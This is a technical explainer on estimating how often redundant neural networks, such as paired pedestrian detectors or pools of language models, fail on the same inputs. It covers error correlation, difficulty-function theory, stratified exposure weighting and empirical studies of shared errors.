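# Estimating how often redundant neural networks fail together on hard and rare inputs

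## Redundant networks and the quantity to be estimated

Redundancy means giving one job to two or more components so that it still gets done when one fails. An aircraft carries several instruments that measure altitude, and a nuclear plant has more than one way to shut down its reactor. Engineers now use the same idea with neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. An automated car might run two networks that both detect pedestrians, and brake if either one finds somebody. How much the second network adds to safety depends on how often it misses the same pedestrians as the first.

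Anyone who argues that a car with redundant networks is safe needs to estimate how often those networks miss the same thing. This is difficult because joint misses are rare, so a test may contain only a handful. They also tend to occur in particular conditions, such as darkness or rain, that ordinary test data barely cover.

In a system with two such networks, A and B, both receive the same road images, and the system fails only if both miss a pedestrian. Each network is a channel, one of two or more redundant components that do the same safety task. In what follows, a failure is a miss, and false alarms are a separate problem. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, expect more false alarms as the number of networks grows, since any single network can trigger the brakes. Some designs therefore wait until several networks agree.

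The estimate also depends on what counts as one input. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of redundant software, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) use the term "demand" for one occasion on which a safety system has to act, including how that occasion unfolds over time. For a car, a demand could be one encounter with one pedestrian. A camera takes 20 to 30 pictures a second, so a single encounter yields dozens of nearly identical images, and a tester who counts each as a separate trial overstates the evidence. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials.

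### One table of detections and misses

Suppose testers collect 10,000 images, one per encounter, and record what each network does. The counts are illustrative.

| | B detects | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detects | 9,640 | 160 | 9,800 |
| A misses | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

A joint failure occurs when both channels fail on the same input, as they do here on 40 images. The joint failure rate is the probability of a joint failure on an input drawn from intended use. If the test images resemble intended use, which is a strong assumption, the estimate from the table is 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. For a pool of three or more models, the probability that all of them fail on the same input is called the all-fail rate.

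Each network misses 2% of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, which is the independence baseline. That corresponds to about 4 images, but the observed count is ten times as high.

The error correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two channels' results, with each miss scored as 1 and each detection as 0. Statisticians also call it the phi coefficient when both variables are yes-or-no. To get it, subtract the independence baseline from the joint failure rate, then divide by the product of the two standard deviations. A channel that fails with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so with equal failure rates the product is simply p(1 − p):

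ρ = (0.004 − 0.0004) / (0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 0.18

A correlation of 0.18 corresponds to ten times the joint failures that independence would give, even though it looks weak on a scale from −1 to 1. Gottschalk and colleagues rearrange the formula to show why. For two channels with the same small failure rate p, the joint failure rate is roughly ρp + p². Here ρp is about 0.0037 and p² is 0.0004, so the correlation term dominates. It does so until ρ falls to about p, which is 0.02 here.

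The beta factor is the fraction of one channel's failures that also occur in the other. Of the 200 images A misses, B also misses 40, so the beta factor is 0.20 for A. If B had missed 400 images, including those 40, the beta factor would still be 0.20 for A but only 0.10 for B. When the channels have different numbers of failures, it is therefore necessary to state which channel's failures are in the denominator.

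This measure comes from nuclear engineering, where its definition is slightly stricter. In a handbook for risk analysts, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses β to split a component's failure probability Q into an individual part, (1 − β)Q, and a part with a shared cause, βQ. A table of joint misses can't separate the two cleanly, because a few of the 40 would have happened by chance. Solving for the NRC's β with these counts gives about 0.19, which is close to the simpler measure, and the difference rarely matters when failure rates are low. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, add that a shared failure requires both a cause and a coupling factor, which lets the cause reach several components. For two pedestrian detectors, the cause might be darkness and the coupling factor a common shortage of night-time training images. Bao and colleagues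 had little failure data for the reactor software they studied, so they derived β from analysts' scores for matters such as diversity, separation and testing. An assessor who has labelled images can estimate β by counting failures instead.

Once the two failure rates are known, any one of the joint failure rate, the error correlation and the beta factor determines the other two. All of them are averages over the whole test set, so the table would be the same whether the 40 joint misses were scattered among ordinary street scenes or concentrated in a few dark ones.

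### Why safety arguments turn to redundancy

Testing the pair as one system until its failure rate is clear would be simpler, but it can require too much data. Showing with confidence 1 − α that the failure rate is below p takes about −ln(α)/p trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, Littlewood and colleagues give around 4,600 failure-free trials for a failure probability of one in a thousand, and 46,000 for one in ten thousand. Testing on that scale is feasible, and engineers completed a test of this kind for the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. But each tenfold reduction in the target failure rate requires ten times as much data. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that showing that a self-driving car kills fewer people than human drivers do would take trillions of labelled images.

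If the channels failed independently, far less testing would be needed. A joint failure rate of one in ten thousand would require a rate of only one in a hundred from each channel. About 530 failure-free inputs per channel would be enough to show this, compared with 46,000 for the pair as a whole. (The figure is 530 rather than 460 because the claims about both channels must hold at once.) The automotive safety standard ISO 21448 allows manufacturers to use this approach. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to reduce road testing, reports that the approach requires analysing whether the channels are independent and including any dependence in the statistical model.

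Most of the difficulty lies in that condition. Littlewood and colleagues write that experience with redundant software has shown the assumption of independence to be untenable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) distinguishes faults from weak performance. Technical measures can often stop a hardware or software fault from spreading between channels. Influences that make perception itself worse are harder to deal with, and using different types of sensor can reduce their common effect but not remove it. So the assessor still has to estimate the joint failure rate, and needs to concentrate a limited number of test inputs where joint failures are likely.

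### Exposure weights

The joint failure rate is defined for intended use, while the table describes a test set. An exposure weight connects the two. It is the share of intended-use inputs that fall in a given group, such as encounters at night.

Split the 10,000 images by light. Say 9,000 come from daytime and include 9 joint misses, a rate of 0.1%. The other 1,000 come from night and include 31, a rate of 3.1%. If 30% of the car's real encounters happen at night, the joint failure rate in use is

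0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 3.1% = 1.0%

which is two and a half times the raw figure of 0.4%. The usual statistical error bars give no warning of this. A 95% interval around the raw figure runs from about 0.3% to 0.5%, and collecting more images in the same nine-to-one mix would only tighten it around the wrong number.

Zhao calls the full set of such weights the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of demands and conditions in use. Public test sets seldom match an actual operational profile, partly because daylight footage is easier to collect. In *NightSteps*, Takken and You (2026) examined the datasets researchers use to predict whether a pedestrian will cross the road. PIE, the most common, has no night-time clips, and JAAD has 3 out of 347. Pedestrian detection sets can lean heavily towards either day or night. The benchmarks in *Pedestrian Detection by Exemplar-Guided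 Contrastive Learning* (2021) include CityPersons, a daytime collection, and NightOwls, whose images all come from night and dawn. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) also lists EuroCity Persons, which covers day and night in 31 cities, but even a mixed set has the right weights only if its mix matches the conditions in which the car is used.

Some test sets are deliberately unrepresentative. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which is meant to find failures so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which is meant to estimate how often failures will occur in use. A debug set is full of hard and suspicious cases, so its failure rate is not an estimate of the rate a driver will experience. Its results can still help estimate that rate if the testers know how much more often each kind of case appears in the test than in use, and reweight the results accordingly.

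Carmakers often don't know how much weight to give night driving, because nobody has measured the exposure. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), from GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, reports that 76.5% of American pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened after dark, among those with known lighting. That percentage shouldn't be used as the weight for night, because it reflects both how much people walk at night and how dangerous it is to do so. Separating the two requires data on distances walked, and GHSA notes that no high-quality national figures exist. A carmaker would probably have to estimate the weight from its own vehicles' recordings.

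### Strata and slices

Day and night in the example are strata, which are groups of inputs fixed before anyone sees the results. Every input belongs to exactly one stratum, so the exposure weights add up to 1 and the weighted sum gives an overall rate. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports that sampling by strata can also sharply reduce the number of labels needed for a precise accuracy estimate. One way it forms strata is to cluster images by the model's predictions, which needs no labels and so can be done before anyone sees the results.

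A slice is more loosely defined and can be any describable subset of inputs, such as pedestrians at night in rain. Slices may overlap. A child crossing a road in the rain at midnight belongs to the slices for children, night scenes and rain, so adding up slice results does not give a valid total.

Engineers can choose slices by intuition or find them with an automatic search, known as slice discovery. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the search problem formally. Given a trained model and validation data, the goal is to find functions that assign 1 to examples inside a slice and 0 to those outside, such that the average loss inside the slice exceeds the average over all inputs by more than a chosen threshold. The examples inside should also be coherent enough for a person to interpret. For two pedestrian detectors, the natural loss is 1 when both miss and 0 otherwise.

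*HiBug2* (2025) characterises each slice by its average performance and its number of examples. As a description narrows from "night" to "night in rain" to "children at night in rain", the number of examples cannot rise, but performance may move either way. A search among narrow slices therefore compares small samples, some of which will show very poor performance by chance.

A slice on which the networks perform very badly may hardly matter if its exposure weight is tiny. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Repairing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

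### The order of the work

The assessor first chooses a measure of difficulty, because joint misses concentrate on inputs that are hard for any network. The theoretical ideal is the difficulty function, which gives the probability that a channel drawn at random from a development process fails on a given input. In practice, the assessor has to use an observable proxy. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical pair of perception channels, one impaired by occlusion and small objects and the other by dense traffic and distance. A conventional fault tree treats these conditions as independent, but dense traffic also occludes people, so the two channels tend to have trouble at the same time.

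Next the assessor divides the data into strata along the chosen measure, samples from each one, estimates a joint failure rate in each, and combines the rates using exposure weights. The assessor then searches for slices, because the worst conditions may be ones that nobody thought to make into a stratum. The search favours subsets with high observed failure rates, including some that are high only by chance, so its results need correcting. The simplest remedy is to find slices in a discovery set and measure their failure rates in a separate estimation set. Some inputs, such as a kind of weather absent from every recording, will still fall outside both the strata and the slices, and the assessor has to put an upper bound on the damage from those.

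The work should produce a joint failure rate, its uncertainty, and the conditions under which the rate is much higher. In the example, the rate is 1.0% overall, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.3% if the 30% share for night is exact, and it rises to 3.1% in darkness. A regulator who saw only the 1.0% would not know that the same pair of networks would fail together a tenth as often in a car restricted to daylight and three times as often in a van that delivers at night.

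## Why a low average correlation can hide frequent joint failure

Two teams can train pedestrian detectors separately and still produce networks that miss the same people, because both networks tend to miss pedestrians who are hard to see. Researchers worked out the consequences of this kind of shared difficulty for ordinary software in the 1980s, and their mathematics also applies to trained networks. It shows how two networks with an error correlation close to zero can still fail together several times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

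### Inputs that are hard for every channel

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine a population of programmers who could each write a program to the same specification. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the proportion of those programs that fail on input x. For neural networks, the population would be all the networks that one development process might produce, for example from different random starting weights or different samples of training images. If an image shows a pedestrian in a dark coat and half of those networks would miss the pedestrian, the image has a difficulty of 0.5.

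Now draw two networks independently from this population and show both of them image x. Each misses with probability θ(x), so both miss with probability θ(x)². Once the image is fixed, learning that the first network failed reveals nothing about the second, a property that statisticians call conditional independence. To get the expected joint failure rate in use, average θ(x)² over the images that the car will meet:

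E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var[θ(X)]

Here X is an input drawn at random from intended use, and the equation rearranges the definition of variance. The mean difficulty E[θ(X)] is the average failure rate of a single network, so its square is the independence baseline. The remaining term is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative, so two networks from the same process will on average fail together at least as often as independence would predict. The two rates are equal only if all inputs that occur in use are equally hard.

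Two networks can fail independently on any given image and still have dependent failures overall, because the next image is not known in advance. When the first network fails, the image was probably a hard one, so the second is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and colleagues give a toy example with five possible demands. One of them makes up 99% of use, and no program fails on it. The other four have difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands, so if two programs failed independently, they would fail together on about 0.003%. The formula gives a joint failure rate of 0.37%, which is 110 times as high. Once one program has failed, the chance that the other fails on the same demand rises from 0.58% to 64%.

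Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe the dependence between failures, because the probability of a shared error varies across inputs.

The derivation requires the two draws to be independent, which is a strong condition. *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (Salako, 2012) ties this condition to isolation between the teams, meaning that somebody working inside one team should be unable to tell from its work whether the other team exists. Even isolated teams may share influences, such as the same education, that make their choices dependent. Two networks trained on the same images share an influence of this kind. One remedy is to treat the training set as fixed and define difficulty as the chance that a network trained on that set fails. Salako's more general difficulty function permits this. The networks are then independent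 on each image again, but difficulty tends to vary more, because a kind of pedestrian missing from the training set is hard for nearly every network trained on it.

### Two development processes

In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to channels that come from different processes, such as teams that must use different programming languages. Each process has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

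E[θ_A(X) θ_B(X)] = E[θ_A(X)] E[θ_B(X)] + Cov[θ_A(X), θ_B(X)]

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose one network uses an ordinary camera and the other a thermal camera. Half of all encounters happen at night, when the ordinary camera misses 9% of pedestrians and the thermal one misses 1%. The other half happen on hot days, when the road is as warm as a person and the two rates are reversed. Each network misses 5% overall, so the independence baseline is 0.25%. But in either condition, both miss with probability 0.09 × 0.01, so the expected joint failure rate is only 0.09%. If both networks used ordinary cameras, they would be expected to both miss 0.41% of pedestrians.

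If an assessor could show that the covariance was negative, the independence baseline would safely overestimate the probability of joint failure. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify that assumption in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment, in which other researchers had planted errors in programs. But the case was contrived, and establishing the correlation took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other.

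A small share of hard encounters can also turn the covariance positive. If 2% of encounters happen in heavy rain, where each of the two cameras misses 40% of pedestrians, and the other 98% stay as before, the joint failure rate rises to 0.41%, above the baseline of 0.32%. The cameras still complement each other perfectly in 98% of encounters.

### A measured difficulty function

Measuring θ(x) takes far more programs written for the same task than a safety project ever has, but programming contests produce enough. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, reproduce a difficulty function measured on around 3,000 first submissions for one fairly simple mathematical problem. The programs take two numbers as input, so the difficulty function forms a surface over a plane. It ranges from 0.10 to 0.23, so the hardest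 input is only 2.25 times as hard as the easiest. With a surface this flat, even the least favourable mix of inputs would put the expected joint failure rate only about 17% above the independence baseline.

That result offers limited reassurance because the programs were poor, with at least a tenth of them failing on every input. A safety channel that fails 2% of the time could have a difficulty near zero on most inputs and near one on a few. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) used a contest archive of more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems and found that unreliable programs fail almost independently. Pairing reliable programs reduced the failure rate by a factor of around 100 on average, but if programs that fail once in 100,000 demands failed independently, pairing them would reduce it by a factor of 100,000.

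Salako describes a related analysis of three contest problems, in which researchers simulated better development by removing the worst programs from the pool. At first, pairs of programs performed nearly as well as they would if their failures were independent. As the pool improved, pairs performed much worse than independence would predict, although in one of the three problems the gap shrank again among very reliable programs. A likely explanation is that poor programs fail for many reasons on many different inputs, whereas the failures that remain in better programs are mostly on hard inputs. Carmakers want reliable networks, so the flat surface is probably the wrong model for them.

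Assessors can't directly measure how difficulty varies across inputs. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) used 36,123 programs for a single specification. No carmaker will train that many pedestrian detectors, so an assessor can only roughly estimate difficulty from the results of a few models.

### Two networks that already exist

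The theory so far averages over channels that might have been built, but a car carries two particular networks with fixed weights. Each network returns the same answer whenever it is given the same image, apart from tiny numerical differences on some hardware. On any single image, each network either detects the pedestrian or misses, so the probability that both miss is 0 or 1. Their failures on a given image are independent, but only trivially, because both outcomes are already determined.

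In the toy case with five demands, the 0.37% is an average over all the pairs that might be drawn, so it can be a poor guide to an actual pair. Two of the four possible programs fail on exactly the same demands, and a system made from them would fail 0.85% of the time, as often as either program alone. Other pairs have no failures in common.

Knight and Leveson (1986) found something similar when they ran 27 programs, written independently to one specification, on a million inputs each. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of those inputs, far more than if they had failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority-voting systems of three programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, yet some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. Conversely, Bishop and Strigini point out that the expected joint failure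 rate can exceed the baseline even when most pairs show zero or negative correlation, because a few bad pairs can outweigh them.

For two fixed networks, let ω_A(x) be 1 if A misses the pedestrian in image x and 0 if it doesn't, and define ω_B(x) in the same way. The joint failure rate is then

p_A p_B + Cov[ω_A(X), ω_B(X)]

where p_A and p_B are the networks' failure rates. This has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's formula, but here the covariance measures how far two actual sets of missed images overlap. Salako rewrites it as the probability that both fail times the probability that both succeed, minus the product of the probabilities that only A and only B fail. When both channels are reliable, both succeed nearly all the time, and even a small number of joint failures makes the covariance positive. For two networks that each miss 2% of pedestrians, it is negative only if fewer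 than 4 images in 10,000 defeat both. This may be why no pair of programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment that ever failed together had a negative correlation.

### Splitting the covariance

A single image has no failure rate strictly between 0 and 1, but a group of images does. An assessor can therefore estimate rates by stratum, such as day and night, and ask how much of the dependence the strata account for. For stratum s, write w_s for the exposure weight, p_As and p_Bs for the two failure rates and j_s for the joint failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues show that the overall joint failure rate is the sum of three parts:

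- the independence baseline, p_A p_B
- between-stratum dependence, Σ w_s (p_As − p_A)(p_Bs − p_B)
- within-stratum dependence, Σ w_s (j_s − p_As p_Bs)

Between-stratum dependence is positive when both networks do worse in the same strata. Within-stratum dependence is what remains when we compare the networks only under the same conditions.

Take the 10,000 images from the earlier example, 9,000 by day and 1,000 by night, with 9 joint misses by day and 31 by night. Suppose that each network misses 90 pedestrians by day, or 1%, and 110 by night, or 11%. The joint failure rate of 0.40% exceeds the baseline of 0.04% by 0.36 percentage points. With the test set's own mix of day and night, the split is:

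| | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Between strata | 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.02)² + 0.1 × (0.11 − 0.02)² | 0.09 points |
| Within day | 0.9 × (0.001 − 0.01²) | 0.08 points |
| Within night | 0.1 × (0.031 − 0.11²) | 0.19 points |

Darkness itself explains only a quarter of the excess. More than half of it arises among the night images, so something else about them, perhaps rain or dark clothing, must be making both networks fail. An assessor looking for the cause should examine the night images first.

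The split between within-stratum and between-stratum dependence depends on the choice of strata. If the assessor divided night into wet and dry, some of the within-stratum dependence would probably become between-stratum dependence. If every image were its own stratum, all of the dependence would be between strata, because each network has only one result, pass or fail, on each image. Within-stratum dependence therefore measures what a particular division leaves unexplained.

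Estimating each network's failure rate by stratum and assuming independence only within each stratum is better than assuming independence overall, but still optimistic. For day and night, this gives a joint failure rate of 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.11² = 0.13%, which is three times the estimate that assumes independence overall and a third of the true rate. Littlewood and colleagues expect failures within a stratum to be positively dependent in most cases, because a restricted class of demands tends to pose similar problems to both developers. They therefore suggest that regulators treat the result as a claim limit, the lowest joint failure rate a developer may claim on this kind of evidence.

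### A rare slice behind a correlation of 0.04

Suppose 0.1% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in dense fog. Each of the two networks misses a pedestrian with probability 0.9 in fog and 0.02 elsewhere. Within each of these two conditions, their misses are independent.

Out of 100,000 encounters, 100 happen in fog, and both networks miss the pedestrian in 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 of them. They both miss in about 40 of the other 99,900. So 67% of the 121 joint failures occur in the 0.1% of encounters that happen in fog. Each network misses 2,088 pedestrians, so if their errors were independent, we would expect about 44 joint failures. The actual number is 2.8 times as high, even though the error correlation is only 0.038.

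As in the earlier table of detections and misses, a small correlation goes with a joint failure rate many times what independence would predict, because failures are rare. At a failure rate of 2.1%, every 0.01 of correlation raises the joint failure rate by 47% of the independent baseline. This percentage grows as failures become rarer, so the correlation is most misleading for the reliable channels that safety arguments need.

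An ordinary test could easily miss the problem. In a test on 1,000 images, two independent networks would often show a correlation of 0.03 in either direction by chance, so a result of 0.038 would not stand out. There is also a 37% probability that none of the 1,000 images contains fog, and the test would then cover only conditions in which the networks fail independently.

If the car moves to a foggy stretch of coast, where fog accounts for 1% of encounters, the failure rates in fog and in clear air stay the same. Each network's overall failure rate rises only from 2.1% to 2.9%, but the joint failure rate rises sevenfold, from 0.12% to 0.85%, and 95% of joint failures now happen in fog. The correlation also rises, to 0.27, so a correlation measured inland can't be relied on at the coast, even for the same networks.

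In both places, the two networks' misses in fog overlapped only by chance. They could instead overlap completely. With 0.1% fog again, for example, both networks might miss the same half of the pedestrians in fog.

| | Fog 0.1%, chance overlap | Fog 1%, chance overlap | Fog 0.1%, always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each network | 2.09% | 2.88% | 2.05% |
| Independence baseline | 0.044% | 0.083% | 0.042% |
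| Joint failure rate | 0.121% | 0.850% | 0.090% |
| Joint failure rate ÷ baseline | 2.8 | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| Error correlation | 0.038 | 0.27 | 0.024 |
| Share of joint failures in fog | 67% | 95% | 56% |

The correlation falls from 0.038 to 0.024. Part of this drop reflects a real improvement, since each network now does better in fog and the joint failure rate falls too. But the second network now catches none of the first network's misses in fog, whereas it caught a tenth of them when the overlap was due to chance. About half of the excess over the baseline is now within-stratum dependence.

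An assessor who tested the networks separately in fog would find that each misses 50%, and might multiply the two figures to get an expected joint failure rate of 25%. The true rate is 50%, because they miss the same 50%. Even after identifying the right slice, the assessor therefore has to run both networks on the same foggy images and count how often both fail.

### Three or more channels

With two channels, the failure rates and the correlation do at least determine the joint failure rate, however easily a reader may misjudge the result. With three or more, even that is no longer true. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pools can agree on every model's error rate and on every pairwise correlation and still have different all-fail rates. The mathematics is classical, and a small case is enough to show it. Three models, A, B and C, answer four equally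 common queries:

| Query | Wrong in pool 1 | Wrong in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | C |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | A |

In both pools, every model is wrong on half of the queries, and any two models are both wrong on exactly a quarter, as they would be if their errors were independent. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero. But the models in pool 1 are never all wrong on the same query, while those in pool 2 are all wrong on a quarter of the queries. Since the pairwise figures are identical, any formula based only on them gives the same result for both pools. For the same reason, testers of a car with three pedestrian detectors have to count the images that all three miss.

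Chen tested whether the pairwise figures are a fair guide in practice, using 67 language models from 21 providers and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model had attempted, an all-fail rate of 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

Chen used a standard statistical model to predict the all-fail rate from the pairwise figures. It assumes that each language model has a hidden score on each problem and fails when that score falls below a threshold. The scores follow a normal distribution and are correlated because part of each score comes from a factor common to all the language models, which can be thought of as how easy the problem is. The correlation between two hidden scores, called the tetrachoric correlation, can be estimated from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here it averaged 0.78, which implies an all-fail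 rate of 2.1%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4 times).

Mistakenly using the Pearson correlation between the models' right-or-wrong results in the hidden-score model would make this gap look far larger. That correlation averaged only 0.53, which gives a predicted all-fail rate of 0.16%, and the observed rate is 32 times as high. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis. Both the Pearson and tetrachoric correlations are legitimate, but the hidden-score model requires the tetrachoric one. For example, the two pedestrian detectors with 40 joint misses in 10,000 images have a Pearson correlation of 0.18 and a tetrachoric correlation of about 0.55. With 0.18, the hidden-score model predicts about 10 joint misses instead of 40.

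Chen fitted a separate correlation for every pair of the 67 models instead of using one average, but this raised the prediction only to 2.3% and did not close the gap that remained after the correct calculation. A different statistical model, which allows extreme failures to cluster more, gave 2.6%. Chen attributes the gap to problems that every model in the pool fails. If these make up a fixed share of all problems, the all-fail rate can never drop below that share, whereas the hidden-score model's prediction keeps falling towards zero as models are added. The data fit this explanation, since prediction and observation agreed for randomly chosen pairs of models, and the ratio between them climbed steadily as the pool grew.

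If a third detector missed the same half of the pedestrians in fog as the first two, the all-fail rate would be 0.051%. With ten such detectors, it would still be 0.050%, because all ten would miss those same pedestrians.

Seventeen problems are few for estimating a ratio, and some of them may not be real failures. If the answer key is wrong, models that solve the problem correctly are marked wrong, and it looks as if every model failed. To guard against this, Chen ran a second test on competitive programming and kept only problems whose accepted reference solution passed the grader. All 18 models in that test failed on the same 5 of 63 problems, about 3.1 times the predicted rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.2. Chen also left out models built to reason at length before they answer, so these rates describe the pools tested and don't show the limit of what AI can solve.

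The measured rate of joint failure also depends on how the test defines a failure. In a pool of 52 models, at least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Chen then gave 18 models questions from the same set without the answer options, and all 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. A panel of language models graded these answers, and the count ranged from 3 to 19 depending on how strict the panel had to be. Guessing probably explains much of the difference between the two formats. If 52 models each pick one of four options at random, the chance that all of them are wrong is less than one in a million. A pedestrian detector can also succeed by luck, for instance if the test counts any box near the person as a detection. A pool that produces many stray boxes would then seem to have almost no joint failures, even on pedestrians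 that none of its networks recognised.

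## What tests of trained networks show about shared failures

The theory of shared difficulty predicts that two networks will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but not how much more often. Experiments on trained networks give an assessor a rough starting figure. Most of these experiments report a single average over a whole test set, and nearly all use networks that fail far more often than a safety channel should.

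### Networks that look at the same images

Two studies from 2021 showed how much the failures of different networks can overlap. For *Trivial or Impossible* (2021), Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained 13 variants of an image classifier called ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The variants differed in features such as architecture, learning rate, starting weights and the sample of training images. On average, they classified 69% of the 50,000 test images correctly.

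The researchers compared the networks by error consistency, which measures how often two networks are both right or both wrong, beyond what chance would produce. When two networks have the same failure rate, error consistency equals the error correlation. It was near 0.7 whatever the researchers varied. Changing the architecture made no more difference than random variation in the hardware's arithmetic. When each network misclassifies 31% of images, a correlation of 0.7 means that the two fail together on about 25% of images, compared with 10% if their failures were independent.

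All 13 networks misclassified the same 14.3% of the images, about 7,000. If their errors had been independent, they would probably not have all misclassified even one image. All 13 correctly classified another 48.2% of the images.

Meding and colleagues then repeated the count with 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including one trained on images with captions and one trained to resist deliberate attacks. They called 46.0% of the images trivial and 11.5% impossible. Because they allowed one model to differ from the rest, the share of images that all 11 models got wrong may be somewhat lower than 11.5%.

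When they removed the trivial and impossible images, error consistency fell sharply, in many cases towards zero. They concluded that the mix of easy and hard images had caused most of the agreement. But they chose which images to remove based on the networks' own results, which lowers the correlation by itself. With only two networks, removing every image that both got right or both got wrong would leave a correlation of −1, however similar the networks were. The effect is weaker with 13 networks, but if difficulty were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the selection alone would still cut the correlation from 0.33 to 0.22.

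An assessor needs to recognise hard images before seeing the results, and this seems at least partly possible. People shown one trivial and one impossible image correctly told them apart 81% of the time.

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found more variety among small image classifiers. Two convolutional networks, the same type as ResNet-18, made strongly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of other types of model. However, the researchers trained the models on just 2,000 images, tested them on 500 and didn't try to make them accurate. Inaccurate models can fail for many reasons, as the programming contests showed, so this is weak evidence that mixing types would help accurate ones.

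Object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them, are closer to what a car uses. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and compared all 21 pairs. For each image, they counted the errors that both detectors made, including misses and false alarms, and divided that count by the total number of real objects and false alarms. They then averaged the results over the images.

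Pairs from the YOLO family of detectors shared errors on about 15% of objects. The best of the 21 pairs, FCOS and SSD, shared errors on 7%. Nagao and Machida recommend mixing architectures, but the worst pair, SSD and YOLOv5n, was also mixed and shared errors on 16%.

Their figures also allow a rough comparison with independent errors. In both the YOLO pairs and the best pair, each detector is wrong on about 20% of objects, so if errors were independent, both detectors would be wrong on about 4%. The best pair fails together nearly twice as often as that, and the YOLO pairs about four times as often. Using several cameras helped less than using several detectors. With five cameras spread across 1.2 metres, all feeding the same detector, 10% of objects were wrong in every view, while with five different detectors on one camera, 4% were wrong for every detector. The simulator can vary the weather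 and the time of day, but Nagao and Machida report only averages.

### When lower correlation does not mean fewer joint failures

In the other 2021 study, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or the animals and vehicles in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. They varied the training data, the architecture and how they set the starting weights. Only separate training data made much difference, and even the most diverse pairs had correlations of about 0.6.

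Separating the data also reduced the networks' accuracy, from 91.2% to 89.6% on letters and from 72.3% to 66.3% on photographs. The joint failure rate, calculated from these accuracies and the correlations, did not improve even though the correlation fell. The table compares the least and most diverse pairs and adds a similar comparison between language models.

| Change | Error correlation | Joint failure rate |
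|---|---|---|
| Letters: everything shared → nothing shared | 0.71 → 0.58 | 6.5% → 6.5% |
| Photographs: everything shared → nothing shared | 0.73 → 0.65 | 22% → 26% |
| Language models, first method: same family → different families | 0.36 → 0.26 | 9.8% → 8.9% |
| Language models, second method: same family → different families | 0.42 → 0.35 | 8.4% → 8.9% |

The last two rows come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which tested 15 language models from five families, such as Llama and Qwen, on judging whether claims were true. Two models fail jointly here when both judge the same false claim to be true. The researchers used a simple classifier, fitted by two different methods, to read each model's judgment from its internal activity.

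With the first method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation by more than a quarter, but joint failures fell by less than a tenth. With the second, joint failures rose slightly. This was partly because two families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, joint failures still fell by about one percentage point with the first method. That decrease was no longer statistically significant once they compared only models of similar size.

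The formula for the joint failure rate shows why the gain was so small. In the comparison without the two single-model families, about half of the joint failures would have occurred even if the models failed independently. Pairing models from different families reduced the part due to correlation from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, but the independent part rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. Joint failure rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing the actual pair is far more informative than knowing its models' families.

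Reliable channels would gain proportionally more from the same change. If two pedestrian detectors each miss 2% of people, they would both miss the same person only 0.04% of the time if their failures were independent. Reducing their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the joint failure rate from 0.75% to 0.55%, about a quarter. This improvement would disappear if the more diverse detector missed noticeably more people.

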